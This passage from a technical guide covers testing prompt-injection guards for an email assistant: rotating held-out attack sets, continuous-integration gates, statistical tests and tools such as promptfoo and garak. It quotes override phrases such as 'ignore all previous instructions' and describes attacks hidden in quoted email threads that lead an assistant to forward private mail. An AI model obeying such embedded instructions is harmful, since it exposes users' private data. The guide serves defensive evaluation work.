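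The email developer could check for overfitting directly by setting aside half of the attacks until the end, as Kaggle does, and then comparing the scores on the two halves. But with 150 attacks in each half, the scores could differ by 11 points by chance, so the comparison would detect only severe overfitting.

### A rotation schedule

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using the old one as a validation set after each round. The email developer could do the same.

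1. **Prepare two sets from unrelated sources.** One goes into use and the other stays sealed. If the first leaks, the developer can switch at once instead of being tempted to carry on with it.

2. **Fix a budget of looks before the first run.** Eight pass/fail answers on 300 attacks give a margin of 12 points, or 9 points if the set retires at the first pass. With the second option, the pass mark should be 208 of 300 if the developer wants 95% confidence that a passing guard truly catches 60% of attacks like these. Each look should go to a version that the developer would be willing to release, with everyday changes tested on the development set and the regression suite.

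3. **Retire the set** at the first pass, when the budget runs out, or as soon as anyone who works on the guard reads one of its attacks. The runner should then refuse further runs. A set should also have an expiry date, perhaps six months away, because attack techniques age even when nobody uses up the looks.

4. **Move the retired attacks to development.** The developer can now read the misses, train on them and add the important cases to the regression suite. Near-duplicates of the retired attacks have to come out of any set that is still sealed.

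5. **Replace it with new sources.** Another sample from the old sources would restore the number of looks but test the same families. At the changeover, the developer should run the same version of the guard on both sets. If it catches 70% of the old attacks and 50% of the new ones, the next version's 55% is an improvement, although a chart that joined the two sets would show a fall.

The supply of attacks will probably limit this schedule more than the statistics do. A developer who retires a set every two months needs 1,800 new attacks a year from 36 families, more than public sources are likely to provide for an email guard. A developer with only two good new sources a year would do better to run two held-out tests a year and report any results in between as development results.

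## Continuous-integration gates that stop regressions

A new rule, a retrained classifier or a reworded instruction can undo earlier improvements to a guard. The developer may not notice, because they are looking at the attacks that prompted the change. A continuous-integration gate automatically tests each proposed change and blocks it from merging into the main version if a test fails.

Suppose the email developer has stopped using the 300 outside attacks as a held-out test and can now read them. The developer collects more examples of the techniques in the three attack families the guard handles worst, retrains the classifier and commits the result as a proposed change.

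### From commit to merge

On every commit, the test runner runs the new guard on the regression suite, which now includes the retired attacks, and on 1,000 benign messages. The developer can see all of this data, read every failure, and fix the guard and commit again as often as necessary.

The runner uses the held-out set only when the developer has a version ready for release, or on a fixed schedule. It returns only a single total or a pass/fail result. If every commit triggered this test, a developer who makes four commits a day would use up a budget of eight looks in two days.

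It also makes sense to run the visible tests weekly, because a guard that runs as an online service can change without any commit. *Model updates* (Lapine, 2026) describes a release of CrowdStrike's guard that reduced false alarms on words such as "ignore" and improved detection of disguised attacks. Customers got the new models automatically. Even if such an update helps most customers, the updated guard may still miss an attack that the old version caught.

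### What a regression suite can't test

A regression suite tests whether the guard still handles known cases, not whether it can catch new attacks. The suite should record which cases are also in the training data, because the guard may have memorized them.

Munirathinam (2026) reports in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that prompt-shield, an open-source guard, passes all 1,173 of its tests in continuous integration. One of its detectors looks for sudden changes in writing style, which may reveal where an attacker's text begins. With this detector added, the guard caught all 30 attacks in the project's own set of documents. In a second set, where the attacks matched the tone of the surrounding text, the detector alone caught none of 30.

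Munirathinam describes this as a fall in the detector's F1 from 1.000 to 0, but the 1.000 was the combined score of the detector and 26 others, which had caught 24 of the 30 attacks without it. The second set of attacks isn't fully independent, since the project generated it and avoided the capital letters that had made the earlier attacks easy to find. Testing on it still exposed a weakness that rerunning the earlier attacks could not have shown.

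The runner also has to keep the held-out attacks out of the guard. As prompt-shield's *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications* explains, the guard can store each attack it detects and compare later inputs with the stored ones. If this feature is on during a held-out test, the guard will store the attacks it catches, so the runner should test a temporary copy of the guard and delete it afterwards.

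### Writing the conditions

The gate needs explicit conditions that the developer sets before seeing the results. For the email guard, they might look like this:

```
baseline = guard from the last release

on every commit:
    run the regression suite and 1,000 benign messages
    fail if any case ends in an error or has no result
    fail if the guard misses any critical attack
    fail if it flags more than 10 benign messages
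    fail if any family of 50 loses more than 5 catches against baseline

on every release candidate:
    run candidate and baseline on the held-out set
    fail if candidate flags more than 1% of held-out benign messages
    fail if candidate's detection could be over 5 points below baseline's
    return pass or fail, with no text from the test
```

**Critical attacks** might include any that have succeeded in real use and any that would make the assistant forward private mail. The list should be short, because retraining usually changes some decisions. If a retrained guard has a 2% chance of missing each of the 180 attacks the old one caught, a rule requiring it to catch all 180 would reject it 97% of the time.

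**The ceiling on false positives** stops a developer from passing the other conditions by lowering the guard's threshold. The release test also applies a ceiling, using benign mail that the developer hasn't seen.

**The margin for each family** has to allow for harmless changes. Suppose a new version changes its decision on 10% of the attacks at random, with gains and losses equally likely. The chance that at least one of six families loses more than four catches is about 12%. The chance that at least one loses more than five is about 4%, so five is a reasonable margin. This margin doesn't protect the weakest family, because the guard catches only five of its attacks and could lose them all without failing the gate. The developer can put some of those attacks on the critical list to protect them.

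The gate should compare each family's score with the last release rather than the last commit. Otherwise, ten commits could take a family from 48 catches to none without any single commit breaking the rule. Small losses can also build up over several releases, so it helps to record each family's best score.

**The condition on held-out detection** is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version could plausibly be worse by more than a stated margin. Let b be the number of attacks that only the new version catches, c the number that only the old one catches, and n the total. The difference in detection rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

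√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The lower 95% limit is the difference minus 1.645 standard errors. If 30 decisions out of 300 change, half in each direction, the difference is zero and the limit is about −3 points, so the version passes if the margin is 5 points.

The non-inferiority test will sometimes reject a version that is just as good as the old one. With 30 changed decisions, this happens about one time in seven with a 5-point margin and about half the time with a 3-point margin. A developer could avoid these failures by rejecting only versions that are significantly worse, but then bad versions would pass more often when the test is smaller. A smaller non-inferiority test is harder for any version to pass, which is the safer error for a guard.

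### A higher total that hides a loss

The retrained email guard catches 183 of the 300 retired attacks, three more than the last release.

| Family | Last release | New version | Newly caught | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 45 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 43 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 29 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 13 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| F | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 183 | 15 | 12 |

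A gate based only on the average would pass this version, since detection rises from 60% to 61%. The non-inferiority condition would also pass it on these 300 attacks, with a lower limit of −1.8 points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 27 attacks that one version catches and the other misses. If neither version is better overall, each of these is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The statistic is

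(b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 12)² / 27 = 0.33

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.56, so 15 gains and 12 losses are no evidence of an overall difference. But the test compares only the numbers of gains and losses, and all 12 losses are in family A. The guard now misses 14 of that family's 50 attacks instead of 2, so an attacker who uses this technique would get through seven times as often.

For family A alone, the statistic is 12²/12 = 12 and the p-value is about 0.0005. Multiplying by six to correct for testing six families raises it to only 0.003. The test would prove little if all 12 losses came from one template, but the guard would still no longer catch that template, so the gate shouldn't require a significant p-value to block a loss. The family rule blocks this version because 12 exceeds its limit of 5.

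The developer then reads the 12 missed attacks. Suppose they all hide an instruction in a quoted thread, and the new training data contained many harmless quoted threads. Adding attacks of this kind to the training data may fix the problem while keeping the 15 gains.

A quicker fix, though it uses more compute, is to run both versions and flag a message if either one does. Together they catch 195 of the 300 attacks, or 65%. But if each version flags 10 of the 1,000 benign messages, the pair could flag as many as 20.

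### prompt-shield's recorded baseline

A change can also improve detection while causing more false alarms. The prompt-shield project records version 0.3.3's performance in `baseline_v0.3.3.txt`, and Munirathinam used that version's 26 rule-based detectors as the baseline for testing new ones. He switched off the project's machine-learning classifier to isolate the effect of each addition, and he kept the baseline's rule for what counted as a detection.

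One addition compares the words of an input with 187 known attack sequences, using a method that biologists use to find similar stretches in DNA or protein sequences. It gives partial credit for synonyms, so it can recognise "disregard every prior directive" as a version of "ignore all previous instructions".

| Test | Without the new detector | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Deepset attacks caught | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
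| Deepset benign prompts flagged | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject benign prompts flagged | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| AgentDojo attacks caught | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| AgentDojo benign tasks flagged | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |

The new detector would easily pass a gate that checked only Deepset. A 1% limit on the false-positive rate on NotInject would block it, because that rate rises from 0.9% to 3.8%. NotInject is deliberately difficult, so a developer might set a higher limit for it than for ordinary mail, but should choose the limit before seeing the result.

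The prompt-shield project released the detector anyway. It labels the NotInject result "Regression (tune)" and plans to raise the detector's threshold from 0.60 to 0.63, which would turn NotInject into development data. Munirathinam's paper doesn't describe the baseline as a condition for merging, so it is better evidence for recording a baseline than for enforcing one.

### When the same guard gets different results

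Some guards produce different outputs for the same input. Munirathinam notes that the output of prompt-shield's classifier varies between runs and between types of hardware, so the guard may flag an input that scores close to the threshold on one run and allow it on the next.

A gate that requires a perfect score will often fail because of small variations between runs. If 200 cases each pass 99.5% of the time and fail independently, all of them pass in only 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, of runs. The other 63% fail even though nobody has changed the guard. Developers will soon start ignoring the gate or rerunning it until it passes.

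The developer can repeat cases or tolerate a few failures. The table compares these rules for an unchanged guard and for a guard that now misses one of the 200 attacks half the time.

| Rule | Unchanged guard passes | Guard that now misses one attack half the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Run every case once and allow no failures | 37% | 18% |
| Run every case three times and require two passes | 99% | 49% |
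| Retry a failed case up to twice and accept any pass | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| Run every case once and allow three failures | 98% | 95% |

Retrying until a case passes is a poor rule for attacks, because a real attacker can also send the same message again. Requiring two passes out of three is better, although an attack that the guard catches only 80% of the time still passes in 90% of runs. The developer should record every repeat, since an attack that the guard misses one time in five will stand out after a few dozen commits. Tolerating a few failures makes most sense for ordinary cases, where one extra miss matters little. Critical attacks should be run several times, and the gate should fail if the guard misses even once.

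Pinning a model, which means requesting one exact version, stops a supplier's update from changing the test result but doesn't remove random variation. If the live assistant uses the latest model while the test uses a pinned one, the test no longer covers the system people use, so the developer should pin both to the same version. Suppliers also withdraw old versions, which forces upgrades, and the developer should treat each upgrade as a change that has to pass the gate.

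Results can also depend on the order of the tests. prompt-shield has an optional feature that lowers its threshold after a series of suspicious messages from one source. In one test, ten messages that scored 0.65 got past a threshold of 0.7, but the guard then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63. A runner that sends every test message from one address could trigger this feature and measure a higher detection rate than the guard would achieve against separate attackers. Resetting the guard before each case avoids the problem.

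### Exceptions and exact-string fixes

Sometimes a developer has good reason to merge a change that fails the gate. During a live attack, a new version of the guard that blocks the attack may be worth merging even if it catches fewer attacks in another family. The developer should record which condition failed, why the change can't wait and when the exception expires, after which the gate blocks failing changes again. Someone working alone can have the runner send this record to a colleague.

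The expiry date matters because temporary exceptions tend to last. When Munirathinam revised his paper in July 2026, he still listed the fix for the NotInject regression as planned work.

A developer can also get past the gate by changing it, which is less visible. They can raise the margin from 5 to 12, delete the failing cases or replace the baseline with the new results in the same commit that changes the guard. The margins, cases and baseline should therefore be in separate files, and any change to them should have its own commit and explanation.

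The easiest way to make a failed gate pass is to write rules that match the exact text of the missed attacks. The email developer could add 12 rules, each containing a sentence from one of the 12 newly missed attacks. The guard would again catch 48 of the 50 attacks in Family A and the gate would pass, but the guard would still catch only about 72% of new attacks from that family.

A script can find the crudest of these fixes, which copy text from the regression suite into the guard's rules, by searching for any shared run of, say, eight words. It will miss a rule that copies only a short phrase. A better check is to have a colleague write ten variants of the attacks the guard missed, after the fix is made, and require the guard to catch most of them. The team can then add these variants to the suite but will need new ones to test the next fix.

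### What existing tools can check

Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing LLM applications, can block a merge. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, its test command returns exit code 100 if any case fails, which a continuous-integration system can treat as a failed build. The developer can set a lower required pass rate and, if each case has a family label, run one family at a time so that every family has a fixed minimum, such as 43 passes out of 50. To compare a version with the last release attack by attack, the developer needs a short script that reads the saved results of both.

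Promptfoo's *Guardrails* describes one check that passes if the guard doesn't flag a benign input, and another that passes if the guard flags an attack. If the application returns no information from the guard, promptfoo treats the input as unflagged. If somebody accidentally disconnected the guard, all the benign tests would therefore still pass, but the attack tests would fail, so the gate should always run both.

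An optional setting for generated attacks is more dangerous because it passes the whole test whenever the guard flags the attack, even if other checks fail. If the email guard only adds a warning label, the assistant might forward a private thread and still pass. Promptfoo advises using the setting only if a flag means the application blocked the attack.

Promptfoo's *Testing and Validating Guardrails* gives two options, testing the guard alone or testing the whole application with the guard switched on. The email developer could run every attack against the guard alone, then send a few through the whole assistant to confirm that it acts on the guard's decisions.

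Anyone who copies the examples in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* should adapt them for a guard:

- One workflow runs only when the prompts or promptfoo's own settings change. The developer has to add the guard's rules and model files, or a change to the guard won't trigger the test.
- A sample script requires 95% of tests to pass but leaves errors out of the calculation. If 200 of 300 attack tests timed out and the guard caught 96 of the rest, the script would report 96% and pass.
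- The examples install the latest version of promptfoo and reuse saved responses. The developer should pin the tool's version and turn off the saved responses, which may come from an earlier version of the guard.

The same page describes running ordinary tests on proposed changes and automated attacks once a day. This division is sensible because newly generated attacks can change the score even when the guard hasn't changed. The daily attacks are for finding new holes, and the developer can add the useful ones to the regression suite.

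NVIDIA's open-source scanner, garak, sends attack prompts to a model and scores the responses with detectors. *Configuring garak* gives defaults of five responses per prompt and a threshold of 0.5. The threshold applies to a detector's score, according to *Configuration Schema*, so it isn't a minimum pass rate for a build. The scanner's report has a row of results for each pairing of an attack type with a detector, and a script can compare these rows with the last release's. The script should also check that the number of scored responses hasn't dropped, because garak excludes responses it couldn't score from the number evaluated.

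Garak can also supply attacks for testing a guard directly. Munirathinam ran it with a dummy model, saved 5,968 attack prompts and gave them to prompt-shield's rule-based detectors, which caught 55.2%. Testing the guard on the saved prompts at every commit keeps the attacks the same. A developer could also save and reuse attacks from PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for red-teaming AI systems.

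Red Hat's *Add automated AI evaluations to your CI/CD pipeline* (2026) gives an example settings file for EvalHub, an open-source evaluation platform. The file sits alongside the code, specifies the model and the collection of tests to run, and is labeled as a pre-merge gate.

Another Red Hat article uses EvalHub to compare two injection guards on a laptop. Each result could become a gate condition.

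| Measure | Regular expressions | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Benign prompts blocked | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median time per decision | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |
| Time within which 95% of decisions finish | 20.7 ms | 294 ms |
| Time for the whole test | About 1 minute | Just under 3 minutes |

The classifier is much better than the other guard at blocking attacks, but its slowest decisions take about 14 times as long. If the guard has to keep up with incoming mail, the gate also needs a limit on decision time. Both guards would fail a 1% false-positive limit. A three-minute test is short enough to run on every commit.

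### Measuring whether a gate helps

Promptfoo lists catching regressions early as a reason to run these tests, but gives no figures on how many they catch. A gate will stop a regression that breaks one of its conditions, unless someone overrides it. It is harder to know how many real regressions affect the cases in the suite, and how many good changes the gate blocks. The ease.ml/ci trial on eight successive models showed that a gate's decisions can be reasonable, but it did not show that developers who use gates release fewer weakened guards.

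The email developer can partly check the gate by running it on the last 20 versions of the guard, including abandoned ones. A colleague then tests the same versions on attacks from a source nobody has used before. If the gate rejects six versions, but five of them do as well on the new attacks as the versions before them, the gate's margins may be too strict. If the gate passes a version that does much worse on the new attacks, the suite is probably missing an attack family.
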